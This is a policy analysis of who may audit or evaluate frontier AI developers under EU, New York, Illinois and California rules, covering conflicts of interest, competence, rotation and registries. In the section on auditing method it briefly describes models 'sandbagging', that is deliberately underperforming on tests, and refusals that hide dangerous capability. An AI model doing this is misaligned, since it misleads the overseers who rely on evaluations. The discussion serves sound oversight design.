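Only the Digital Services Act sets a fixed waiting period for firms. Under Article 37, an auditor must not have provided the platform with non-audit services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins, and must promise not to provide them for 12 months after it ends. Because the audits are annual, a firm that keeps the job can never sell the platform related advice. If it finishes one audit in August 2027, its promise lasts until August 2028, when it will be finishing the next one.

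The European Commission describes these services broadly in recital 8 of its delegated regulation. They include consultancy on governance and software, training, building or maintaining systems, and moderating content as a subcontractor. They also include developing the platform's internal controls and assessing its compliance for internal purposes, so a firm that sells a platform a "readiness assessment" can't do its official audit a few months later. The Commission also includes one-off tests, such as a third-party test of how well a content moderation system performs. Red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses, seems to be similar work.

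The recital doesn't exclude a firm that has audited the platform's financial statements. This is reasonable as far as self-review goes, because checking the accounts doesn't involve designing a recommender algorithm. It is also practical, since only a few accounting firms can handle audits on this scale. But the firm has a second contract it could lose and may have known the platform's executives for years. A platform that wants to appoint its financial auditor should therefore consider those ties under the general ban on conflicts of interest.

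Platforms can divide an audit among several firms, and the ban covers only services related to "the matters audited". A firm that advised on a platform's advertising register could perhaps audit its protection of children while another firm audits the advertising duties. Hiring the conflicted firm as a subcontractor wouldn't avoid the ban, because every subcontractor must be independent too.

California's AB 1405 covers a narrower range of past work than Europe's 12-month rule but has no time limit. Under the enacted text at CalMatters, an auditor can't conduct an audit that requires it to evaluate its own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. The lack of a time limit makes sense, because if a consultancy wrote a control in 2026 and the developer still used it in 2029, the consultancy would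 still be judging its own work. Europe's 12-month rule would no longer exclude the consultancy, so a regulator there would have to rely on the general ban.

The word "materially" will probably cause disputes. A firm designed a developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities if it drafted them, but not if it only sent two pages of minor comments on somebody else's draft. A consultant who suggests a threshold in a meeting is harder to classify, especially if the developer adopts it unchanged. How the developer used the advice is a better guide to the consultant's role than the title of the contract.

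AB 1405 and SB 315 both expect the auditor to recommend improvements when it finds deficiencies. If the developer follows the advice, the next year's audit will cover a control that the auditor suggested. The legislators can't have meant to disqualify auditors for making these recommendations, so recommending a control must be different from designing it. An auditor can say that no executive should be able to approve a release alone, then leave the developer to decide how to prevent it. If the auditor writes the new approval procedure itself, it has probably gone too far.

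Licensed accountants can follow the AICPA code and their profession's other standards instead of AB 1405's own independence rules. The code sometimes lets an accountant advise an audit client, provided the client makes the decisions and has someone competent to oversee the work. It doesn't let the accountant take over management's responsibility for internal controls. An accounting firm might therefore be able to audit a framework on which it gave limited advice, while a specialist firm that gave the same advice would have to argue that its contribution wasn't material. A state board can take away accountants' licences, which is a good reason to trust them to follow their rules, but it doesn't make them better at spotting their own mistakes.

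New York's rule bars anyone who was ever involved, even slightly, in using, developing or distributing the hiring tool from auditing it. The rule applies only to work on the tool, so a consultancy that wrote an employer's general hiring policy could still audit the software. It is less clear whether a firm that tested the tool for bias before its release could later audit it. If the vendor changed the tool in response to the tests, the firm arguably took part in developing it.

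The tests of operational and management dependence in the EU Code and in GovBuddy's text of SB 813 don't cover self-review well. A firm that wrote a developer's safety framework last year doesn't depend on the developer to operate today, but it is a poor judge of that framework. The California agency must also consider how IVOs identify and manage conflicts, and it could use that clause to adopt a proper rule on earlier work. The gap matters less for the EU Code, since an evaluator who tests a new model usually isn't grading its own tests of the old one.

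### Whether Illinois bars self-review

SB 315 doesn't mention an auditor's earlier work for the developer. It requires a third party to perform an "independent audit" consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Probably the most important open question about eligibility in Illinois is whether those words disqualify an auditor who would be reviewing its own work.

There is a good case that the word "independent" bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. The Act already requires a third party and bans financial interests, so "independent" would add very little if it meant only those two things, and courts generally try to give every word in a statute some effect. The word also has an established meaning among auditors, whose standards require independence and whose ethics codes treat self-review as a threat to it. The Act's purpose supports the same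 reading, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and an assessment by the firm that designed them would be of little use.

The case against starts with the Act's express bans on financial interests and contingent fees, from which a court could infer that the legislature meant to leave other ties alone. The legislature also required disclosure of the audit staff's conflicts, which suggests that it expected some auditors to do the work despite having conflicts. The Act does say that the third party must "conduct audits" consistently with auditing standards, but this may govern how the auditor works and not whom the developer can hire. In the United States, the phrase usually refers to standards for auditing financial statements. Accountants normally examine compliance under separate "attestation" standards, which AB 1405 names and SB 315 doesn't.

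Even if Illinois adopted the accountants' rules, it wouldn't get an absolute ban, because those rules allow some advice to audit clients. On the most sensible reading, a firm that designed or operated the controls under audit isn't independent in any ordinary sense, and a developer that hires it risks a penalty for having no independent audit. A firm that only tested a model probably remains eligible, though a cautious developer would have somebody else review that test.

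Some developers may prefer a narrow definition. Anthropic published a proposed framework for regulating advanced AI in June 2026, and the July 2026 committee analysis in GovBuddy's file on SB 813 quotes its test of independence. The test would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and individual reviewers with major conflicts, but it doesn't mention the firm's earlier work. Anthropic would buy these evaluations and would benefit from a wider choice of firms. Its proposal was for reviews of risk reports, not compliance audits, but an evaluator that had supplied the tests behind such a report would still be reviewing its own work.

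### People who change sides

Someone who joins an audit firm from a developer can have a conflict of interest even when the firm has none. A former head of the developer's safety team knows where to look for problems, but may also have written the procedures under audit and have friends who still use them. A complete ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them at a developer. SB 315 requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with such experts.

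New York's rule bars an auditor from having an employment relationship with the employer or vendor "at any time during the bias audit", but not before or after it. A vendor's employee could in theory resign and start the audit the next working day. In practice, the rule on involvement with the tool would exclude most of the employees whose move would raise concern, including the engineers who built it. Employees who never worked with the tool, such as an accounts clerk, could still move directly to the auditor's side.

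AB 1405's 12-month waiting period covers only former employees who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. A former clerk could work on the audit immediately, but a former head of safety would have to wait a year. After that, the clause wouldn't stop the former head of safety from reviewing their own procedures. The ban on evaluating the auditor's own work might not stop them either, since they did that work as the developer's employee, not the auditor's. The general test of independence would probably stop them if anyone complained. The word "employed" may also miss people who worked at the developer as contractors, so a buyer should ask about them separately.

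Illinois has no waiting period and relies on the disclosure of staff conflicts in the audit report. When the developer publishes the report, it may redact only what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Those grounds would rarely cover an auditor's former job at the developer, so readers will be able to discount a report whose lead author recently left the company, but only after the developer has received the report.

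The disclosure rule covers the conflicts of people who work on the audit and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, but it doesn't expressly cover the firm's own past contracts. If a firm's consulting division wrote the safety framework and a different team audits it, the rule, read literally, could leave the audit team with nothing to disclose. A developer that wants outsiders to trust the result should publish a list of the firm's earlier contracts anyway.

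### The cooling-off period that California dropped

A job offer can influence an auditor more than a fee does, because the auditor would personally receive the salary, while the fee goes to the firm. An auditor who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to please that developer now, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

The first version of AB 1405, in February 2025, barred auditors from accepting employment with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The ban applied "notwithstanding" the part of California's business code that begins with section 16600, which voids most contracts that stop people from practising their trade or profession. The drafters evidently saw that a cooling-off period would be unusual in a state that lets employees move freely between competitors.

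In April 2025 an Assembly committee added the reverse rule, which barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. According to the analysis at CalMatters, the aim was to restrict the "revolving door" further and avoid conflicts of interest. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July analysis, also in the CalMatters file, described both rules as a way "to prevent possible collusion".

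These drafts defined an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation. Because a company might be said to "employ" an audit firm whenever it hires one, the look-back could be read as barring a firm from auditing the same client two years in a row. The enacted version avoids this by referring to individuals and their positions.

The bill stalled in August 2025. The Senate revived and rewrote it with amendments on 25 August 2026, which narrowed the look-back and removed the ban on joining the client after the audit. Under the new text, an auditor can't seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while participating in the audit, but can apply the day after finishing. Both houses passed the bill on 30 August.

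The two legislative analyses of those amendments on CalMatters don't give a reason for removing the ban. The Assembly's analysis mentions the later start date, the exemption for accountants and the state agency's new power to investigate, but not the employment rule. Legislators may have accepted the argument about scarce personnel or been reluctant to override section 16600.

The most likely explanation is that lawmakers were bringing the bill closer to accountancy. The state's Board of Accountancy had warned, in an August 2025 analysis in the CalMatters file, that the bill would create inconsistencies in who could perform audits. CalCPA (2026), which represents the state's accountants, urged policymakers to build on the profession's existing assurance framework. The AICPA code has no general 12-month ban on joining a client. It focuses on auditors who discuss a job during the audit, and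 the enacted text does the same. This evidence is circumstantial, and the accountants' groups may have had no influence on this clause. MLex reported that lawmakers were amending AB 1405 and SB 813 to work together, but that doesn't explain the change, because SB 813 has no employment rule to match.

Removing the ban had some merit. Developers can generally pay more than audit firms, and talented researchers might refuse to work as auditors if that barred them from the best-paid jobs for a year. But the present rule stops only explicit negotiations, so an auditor can still privately hope for a job with the developer. Federal law on listed companies offers a compromise. A member of the audit team can become the client's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant, but the firm then generally can't audit that client for a year. California could apply the same rule to a developer's chief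 executive and head of safety.

A developer could create a cooling-off period by contract if it promised not to hire its auditor's staff, but that promise might itself be void in California and could raise competition-law problems. A safer promise would be to pay another firm to review the work of any auditor who joins the developer's staff within a year. Auditors could still change jobs, but a lenient audit would be more likely to be discovered.

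### The ten-year limit

Article 37 disqualifies a firm that has done these audits for the same platform for more than 10 consecutive years. Years spent auditing the platform's accounts don't count towards the limit. The first platforms came under the audit duty in August 2023, so the limit won't affect anyone until about 2033. None of the other five texts limits repeat audits.

The main argument for rotation is that people stop questioning what they see every year. A new firm looks at old decisions afresh, and the old firm has a reason to be careful if it knows a rival will soon examine the same controls. Rotation also limits how much a friendly auditor can expect to earn from one client.

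However, a new auditor may need a year or more to understand how a large developer makes decisions, and it could miss problems that its predecessor would have recognised. This objection is a little weaker for AI, because models change so quickly that much of an auditor's technical knowledge of them soon goes out of date, though its knowledge of the company lasts longer.

The small size of the market is a more serious objection. Suppose five firms are capable of auditing a developer. One is the present auditor and has served the maximum term, two have recently red-teamed the developer's models, and one helped to write its safety framework. Only one firm is still eligible, and it can charge what it likes or refuse the work. Rotation and strict rules on earlier work are each reasonable, but together they could leave a developer with no eligible auditor. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing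 its next auditor at least 18 months ahead and giving that firm no other work in the meantime.

Ten years is also a long time for preventing familiarity, which usually develops much sooner. The limit applies to the firm, so the same person could lead all ten audits. For listed companies in the United States, the lead audit partner must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. That rule would be a better starting point for AI audits, because it replaces the person most likely to have become too trusting without excluding one of the few available firms. Lawmakers could add a limit for firms once there are enough firms to rotate.

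### One firm, three contracts

Suppose a testing firm that isn't an accounting firm red-teams a developer's new model in March 2028. In June it advises on the developer's safety framework and drafts the section on when to delay a release. In January 2029 it bids to audit the developer's compliance with both Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, starting on 1 February. It owns no shares in the developer, and the developer has paid all the firm's invoices.

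The table applies each definition to both jobs, substituting equivalent work on a hiring tool under New York's law and for a very large platform under the Digital Services Act.

| Definition | Effect of red-teaming in March | Effect of advice in June | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 rule | Doubtful, since testing may count as developing the tool | Probably none, unless the advice shaped the tool | No |
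| Digital Services Act | Ineligible until 1 April 2029 | Ineligible until 1 July 2029 | Yes, subject to the general ban on conflicts |
| EU Code | None, if the firm isn't dependent on the developer | Same | No need |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably none | Probably ineligible | Only if others replace the firm's work |
| California SB 813 | Depends on the state agency's criteria | Same | Depends on the criteria |
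| California AB 1405 | Ineligible if the audit has to evaluate the test | Ineligible, because the firm wrote part of the framework | Only if others replace the firm's work |

The June contract is the main problem. The audit centres on the framework, and the firm wrote the section that matters most when a model turns out to be dangerous. AB 1405 bars the firm from any audit that includes that section. It is less certain that Illinois law does the same, but the developer would risk a penalty of up to $1 million just to avoid finding another firm.

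If the firm had done only the March test, it would have a much better chance. In Illinois, it could argue that it examined the model, while the audit examines the company. Its case would be harder in California, because an "assessment" can count as the auditor's own work. If the developer relied on the March results when it decided to release the model, an auditor checking that decision would have to judge whether the test was good enough.

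The developer could divide the audit and have a second firm review the framework and the March test. This might satisfy AB 1405 if the first firm's part didn't require it to evaluate its own work. But so much of the audit depends on the framework that the first firm would have little left to do. It would be simpler to appoint the second firm for the whole audit and give it the March test results as evidence. The first firm could answer questions about its methods, and the developer could keep using it to test models.

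## Checking technical competence

A firm that has never had anything to do with AI can pass every check on financial ties and earlier work, because it owns no shares in a developer, has never advised one and employs nobody who used to work for one. However, it may be unable to tell a good safety test from a bad one. Most of the texts therefore require some technical competence, but they usually go into less detail about it than about independence.

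### What each text requires

New York's rule requires the auditor to exercise objective and impartial judgment, but not to know anything about statistics, employment law or software. An auditor without this expertise can easily calculate impact ratios by dividing one selection rate by another, but judging whether the data are complete is harder. If a vendor's file leaves out applicants who gave up halfway through an online test, the impact ratios can be arithmetically correct but misleading, and an inexperienced auditor might not think to ask about missing applicants.

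In California, the agency that designates IVOs under SB 813 must consider whether an applicant employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The enacted text, published by CalMatters, doesn't specify what the expertise must be sufficient for. An earlier version specified "to conduct covered audits", a phrase that appears in the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators later dropped it. The change is consistent with the law, which doesn't require an IVO to audit legal compliance, but it leaves the agency to decide what an IVO's staff should know.

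The text of AB 1405 at CalMatters requires a registered auditor to ensure that the people who carry out an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do so competently, including any specialised expertise that the subject requires. A firm therefore can't count the expertise of well-known researchers who don't work on the audit. The audit report must also describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, which should expose some gaps in the team's knowledge. Licensed accountants can instead rely on their profession's own competence requirement, but they and their state board will have to work out how much knowledge of AI that involves.

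The Illinois General Assembly's bill is more specific about the technology. It requires "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that paid a safety researcher for two weeks' advice in 2027 could claim that experience, even if the researcher had no part in the 2028 audit. But the experience is only part of the test, and a firm that didn't use its experts on the audit would struggle to show that it was competent to perform it.

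The word "demonstrated" is hard to apply to the first candidates, because nobody will have carried out an SB 315 audit yet. They will have to rely on similar work, such as model evaluations or audits of cybersecurity controls. The audit report must list everyone involved, so outsiders will at least be able to look up their backgrounds.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires auditors to have proven expertise in risk management, as well as technical competence and capabilities. Recital 9 of the European Commission's delegated regulation explains these requirements. Expertise in risk management covers both the risks that the platform creates for society and "audit risk", the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. Technical competence relates to the particular service, so the auditor of a video platform needs to understand how its recommender system works and what effects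 it has. The Commission reasons that an auditor who knows the subject can tell which information to request and when to challenge dubious evidence.

Recital 10 gives examples of proof of competence, including practical experience in assessing and managing risks, academic work, scientific publications and experience with relevant audits. The platform must check the auditor's competence before appointing the auditor, and the audit report should include the supporting documents.

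### The EU Code's criteria

The most detailed criteria apply to external evaluators, not auditors. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) set them out in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Appendix 3.5, an evaluator is adequately qualified only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has significant domain expertise in the systemic risk concerned, and is technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations.
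- It has appropriate internal and external information security protocols.
- It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

An evaluator has to qualify separately for each risk. The Code requires signatories to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A team skilled at testing whether a model can break into computer networks may know nothing about growing viruses, so one model may need several evaluators.

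The Code requires experience of evaluating models as well as domain expertise. A virologist knows which laboratory steps most amateurs get wrong, but may not know how to get the best performance from a model, and so would need to work with someone who has that experience.

Information security counts as a qualification because evaluators may handle unreleased models, sometimes with most of the safeguards removed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how the new industry should work, that even the test questions and answers may contain information too dangerous to publish. An attacker who can't get into a developer's network might find a ten-person evaluator easier to breach. The other texts are weaker on this point. SB 813's agency must consider lapses in cybersecurity when it writes rules for suspending an IVO. Illinois leaves the matter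 to the developer, which can restrict note-taking or make the auditor read documents on its premises.

Appendix 3.4 gives more detail about the people. Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, and the Code lists qualifications that would indicate either:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
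- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new, equivalent study or work in a field with transferable knowledge.

Any one of the listed qualifications is enough to indicate expertise, and the list is only a guide. It appears to cover external teams as well as a signatory's own staff, because external evaluators work under the same appendix. The allowance for new fields matters most for loss of control, because few people had spent three years testing for that risk when the Code was published.

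The Code's glossary defines independence as freedom from dependence on the signatory and from its control. The definition covers individuals as well as organisations, so a single academic could qualify. But the Code doesn't define "significant" expertise or "appropriate" security, and the signatory initially decides whether a candidate has them.

### Auditing method and knowledge of models

Several of these clauses do not distinguish between two skills that people usually learn in different jobs. An auditor needs auditing method to find out whether an organisation did what it claims, and knowledge of frontier models to judge the quality of what it did.

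Suppose a developer made 200 decisions last year to release or update a model, and skipped a required approval in ten of them. A safety researcher with no audit training might ask for a few typical files and receive five with no problems. An experienced auditor would choose the files at random and would know how many to read. A random sample of 20 files has about a 34% chance of missing all ten failures, while a sample of 60 has less than a 3% chance. The auditor would also check that each approval came before the release, and that whoever signed it had the authority to refuse. This matters in Illinois because the audit report has to assess how the developer appoints and empowers the senior people responsible for compliance.

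Suppose an experienced auditor who knows little about AI opens one of those files. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The file contains a signed test report, dated before the release, with a score of 30%, so everything seems to be in order.

A specialist would ask how many questions the model refused to answer. If it refused 60 out of 100 and answered 30 of the other 40 correctly, it was right on 75% of the questions it answered. A user who found a way around the refusals might get a score well above the threshold. The specialist would also ask whether the developer tested the same version that it released, and whether the model could have been "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming in a test. The Code's rules on model evaluations cover both refusals and sandbagging, but an auditor who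 had never run an evaluation probably wouldn't notice either.

| Text | Auditing method | Knowledge of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 rule | No requirement | No requirement |
| California SB 813 | Left to the state agency | "Sufficient technical expertise" |
| California AB 1405 | Skills the audit needs; recognised industry standards where available | Any specialised expertise the subject needs |
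| Illinois SB 315 | Generally accepted auditing standards | Experience of hiring experts in frontier-model safety |
| Digital Services Act | Expertise in managing audit risk | Technical competence in the audited service |
| EU Code | No requirement | Expertise in each risk, plus experience of evaluating models |

The Code doesn't need to require auditing skill, because its evaluators don't make findings on compliance. But an evaluator could meet all of the Code's criteria and still be a poor choice for the Illinois audit.

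### When nobody qualifies

The EU Code lets a signatory go ahead without an external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

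The exemption is a sensible response to a real shortage of evaluators, but a signatory could abuse it. It applies when a signatory fails to appoint an evaluator, even if some are available. A signatory could offer a low fee and three days of testing, receive no applications, and declare that it had searched. The Code makes this harder to defend because it requires adequate time and resources for evaluators and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A signatory could help convince outsiders that its search was genuine by publishing the terms it offered and the number of replies.

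The Code also exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. The signatory compares the two models separately for each risk and must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

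A developer that has released a large model could use this exemption for a smaller, cheaper version with lower scores, but normally not for a more powerful successor. A model that was no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking might qualify for the exemption on biological risk but not on cyber risk.

The reference model doesn't need to have had an external evaluation itself, which may be a weakness. Signatories can use a model that was on the market before the Code's publication. Apparently they can also use a later model that was itself exempt, provided they completed the rest of its risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the EU's AI Office. Suppose a developer follows an externally evaluated model with five releases, each two percentage points better than the last, and treats every gain as minor. The fifth release would be ten points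 better than the evaluated model. A cautious signatory would compare each new model with the last one that had an external evaluation.

Illinois law has no exemption for a shortage of auditors. If no competent auditor is available, the developer can miss the audit and risk a penalty, or hire the best candidate it can find and hope the attorney general accepts the choice. This will pressure everyone to read "demonstrated competence" generously. The developer would have a stronger case if it kept a record of whom it approached and why they declined, much as is expected under the Code.

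The Digital Services Act deals with the problem by letting several organisations share the work. Under the Commission's regulation, a platform can appoint separate auditors or a consortium, and auditors can hire subcontractors. An accounting firm might examine the platform's controls while a university laboratory tests the recommender system and a research charity assesses the risks to children. Each must be independent and meet the Act's standards of objectivity and professional ethics, but they can meet the competence requirement jointly.

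This is the right approach because the accounting firm can make up for the laboratory's ignorance of sampling, but not for a conflict of interest at the laboratory, whose part of the work would still be suspect. Assessing competence jointly also fits AB 1405's rule on the team's collective skills and Illinois's reference to contracting with experts.

The main danger is that neither partner checks something important. The accounting firm may check that executives approved a release, and the laboratory may check that the tests were well designed, while neither checks that the version tested was the one approved. The European rules require the audit report to specify who was responsible for each part. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. Buyers should require a lead auditor with this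 responsibility even if the law doesn't require one.

### How many evaluators there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described an industry with a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. They gave METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples, and named FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs as specialists in testing safeguards. They also mentioned two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which are unlikely to compete for private audit contracts. This list of nine wasn't meant to be complete, so the true number is higher. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which gives them inside knowledge but also a commercial interest in the subject.

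Even fewer organisations have experience of the work that Illinois will require. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedents for outsiders assessing an AI company's risk culture or internal processes. The nearest examples were recent and limited. METR, for instance, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and had read an unredacted version so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

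In a 2025 letter against AB 1405, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". This was an exaggeration for model evaluation but close to the truth for compliance audits of frontier developers. Anthropic, which supports compulsory evaluation, also seems to consider the supply of evaluators a problem. Its June 2026 framework proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators and help for new organisations entering the field.

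Money as well as skill limits the supply of qualified auditors, because a new firm could have the right experts and still be unable to afford the work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model to investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI provided the access free, but the full price would have been 8% of a year's revenue for an evaluator that brings in $5 million a year.

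An evaluator's published record may also understate its ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. A report may therefore lack detail because of limits the developer set.

### Whether independence rules shrink the pool too far

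Because there are so few evaluators, some people worry that strict independence rules will leave nobody to do the audits. This argument is strongest when applied to individual experts rather than firms. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier models hold shares in the companies that build them, and that excluding them all could leave too few. Former employees of a private company may also struggle to sell their shares quickly.

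How many auditors an independence rule excludes depends on what it bans. A ban on contingent fees excludes nobody who is willing to accept an ordinary contract. A ban on shareholdings by the audit firm, as in Illinois, excludes few firms for long, because most can sell their shares. California's 12-month wait applies only to audits of a person's former employer, so an engineer who left one developer in March can audit another in April.

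Barring firms from auditing any developer whose models they have recently tested could do much more harm. Suppose there are seven evaluators and six developers, and each evaluator tests models for two developers. Each evaluator can then audit the other four, so the average developer has between four and five evaluators to choose from. If each evaluator tests for five developers, it can audit only one, and the average developer has just over one to choose from.

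According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have established relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. A broad ban on auditors that had already tested a developer's models would therefore probably leave the fewest eligible auditors to the developers that had invited the most outside scrutiny, giving developers a reason to avoid it. Neither Illinois nor California has clearly imposed such a ban.

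The European rule that every subcontractor must be independent is hard to meet in a market this small. If the only available expert on a particular biological risk owns shares in the developer, auditors can't get that expertise by forming a consortium, because the expert can't join it. Illinois is more flexible, because it seems to require only that the audit report disclose the expert's shares.

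Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the developer, but let other team members who hold shares take part if they disclose them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they suggest letting recent employees act as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could become a front for a conflicted subcontractor who does all the work, and suggest that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, as Illinois already does, might help.

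The claim is right about very broad bans but mostly wrong about the rules Illinois and California have adopted. It also supports training more auditors. An expert with a small, disclosed shareholding who answers one technical question under supervision is probably less dangerous than an independent team that doesn't know what to ask. But the case for an exception is much weaker when the expert would lead the audit or judge their own former work, because a shortage of experts doesn't make those conflicts less serious.

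### Evidence a buyer can ask for

Certificates and entries on official registers prove less than they seem to, so a buyer should ask for direct evidence of what the team can do. A serious candidate should be able to provide most of the following:

- The names and CVs of the people who will do the work, with the number of days each will spend on it and a promise not to replace them without consent.
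- For each risk within the scope, someone with the kind of background that the EU Code describes, such as a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work.
- Two earlier audit reports, redacted if necessary, including one that contained a serious adverse finding.
- A sampling plan that explains how many records the team will check, how it will choose them and what size of problem it could miss.
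- A trial exercise. The buyer can supply an old file with several known faults, such as a late approval and a test score that counts refusals as wrong answers, and see which ones the candidate finds.
- Signed agreements with any subcontractors, with a separate declaration of independence from each.
- The name of the person who will take responsibility for the whole report and sign it.
- A budget for computing and engineering that shows who will pay for access to the models.
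- The results of a recent outside test of the candidate's information security, and a description of who will be able to see the developer's data and when the candidate will delete it.
- A written list of what the team can't assess. A candidate that claims to cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and corporate governance with four people has probably misunderstood the job.

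## Proving qualification where no body accredits AI auditors

A buyer who has collected the CVs, the old reports and the sampling plan still has to judge them. A company looking for a financial auditor has help, because a state has already examined the accountant and can take away the licence. Nobody yet examines and licenses AI auditors in this way under any of the seven laws and codes. Depending on the law, the buyer must rely on its own checks, the auditor's word, a state agency that hasn't written its rules yet, or the rules of another profession.

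### Nobody, or the company under audit

New York City doesn't approve, register or examine auditors. An employer chooses a firm, and the firm counts as independent unless someone shows otherwise. Job applicants would struggle to do that, because the employer has to publish the date and results of the audit but not the auditor's name. The arrangement costs the city almost nothing and lets small firms enter the market. It is tolerable when the audit is a calculation that another statistician could repeat from the same data, but it would be much riskier for an audit that depends on judgment.

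The Digital Services Act relies on the platform to check the auditor before hiring it. The platform knows which firms it has paid and for what, so it can do part of this check well, but it has little reason to be strict. Regulators see the evidence of the auditor's qualifications only when they receive the audit report, so they can't discover an unqualified auditor until the audit is finished.

Illinois requires the developer to find a qualified auditor and penalizes the developer if it fails. If a developer hired the same firm for its 2028 and 2029 audits and the attorney general then concluded that the firm was never independent, the penalties could reach $4 million. That is a good reason to check the firm's independence, but $4 million is only 0.8% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The developer might worry more about the embarrassment of having to disown two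 published audits.

### Rules to follow later

California's vetoed bill on frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have left most of the definition to a state agency. The Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". The list doesn't mention expertise, although the agency could have argued that an auditor needs it to be effective.

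The regulations were due by 1 January 2027, a year after the first audits. Until then, developers would have had to find a "third-party auditor" that followed "best practices for auditors", with no official definition of those practices. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations, which also had to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

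The bill barred members of this board from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, and reserved seats for experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. It had no matching rules for auditors. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, no one had decided whether an auditor could own shares in the developer or have advised it, what qualifications an auditor needed, or whether anyone would check them.

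Newsom seems to have vetoed the bill for a different reason. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

Unlike its successors, SB 1047 would have barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report and allowed fines of up to $10 million in total for related violations if they broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. A heavy fine can partly replace a qualification test, because an incompetent firm has more to lose by taking the job. But such a fine applies only to firms that break the rules knowingly or recklessly, and many unqualified auditors sincerely believe they are good at the work.

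### California's registry

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors instead. According to the enacted text at CalMatters, it will work like this:

1. The auditor files its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications or accreditations, and a description of itself in no more than 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, which must refer to any standards it applies and describe the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.
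2. It pays an annual fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the system.
3. The Government Operations Agency gives the auditor a unique number and publishes the information on its website, next to a statement that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. The auditor must show the number on all its advertising for these audits.
4. The auditor reports any change that makes the published information materially inaccurate or incomplete within 90 days.
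5. Any individual can report misconduct through the website. The agency keeps each report for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, and shares it with other state agencies if they need it for enforcement.
6. The agency may investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

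Nobody tests the applicant. Two recent graduates with no audit experience could set up a firm, write 500 words about themselves and file a procedure that cites several international standards. The statute doesn't expressly let the agency turn them down. They must still have the skills that each audit needs, but if they lacked them, the agency would probably find out only after someone complained.

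Their advertisements could then display a state registration number, which many customers will mistake for a licence. The disclaimer must appear on the agency's website, but not on the advertisements. California could easily fix this by requiring the same disclaimer on the advertisements.

The legislature also weakened the filing requirement as the bill progressed. According to the August 2025 analysis at CalMatters, an earlier version would have required auditors to file documentation substantiating their claims about their methods. The final version requires only a description of the basis for those claims. For example, an auditor that advertises a 95% success rate at finding unsafe behaviour might have had to supply the test results under the earlier version, but could apparently now just write that the figure comes from internal testing.

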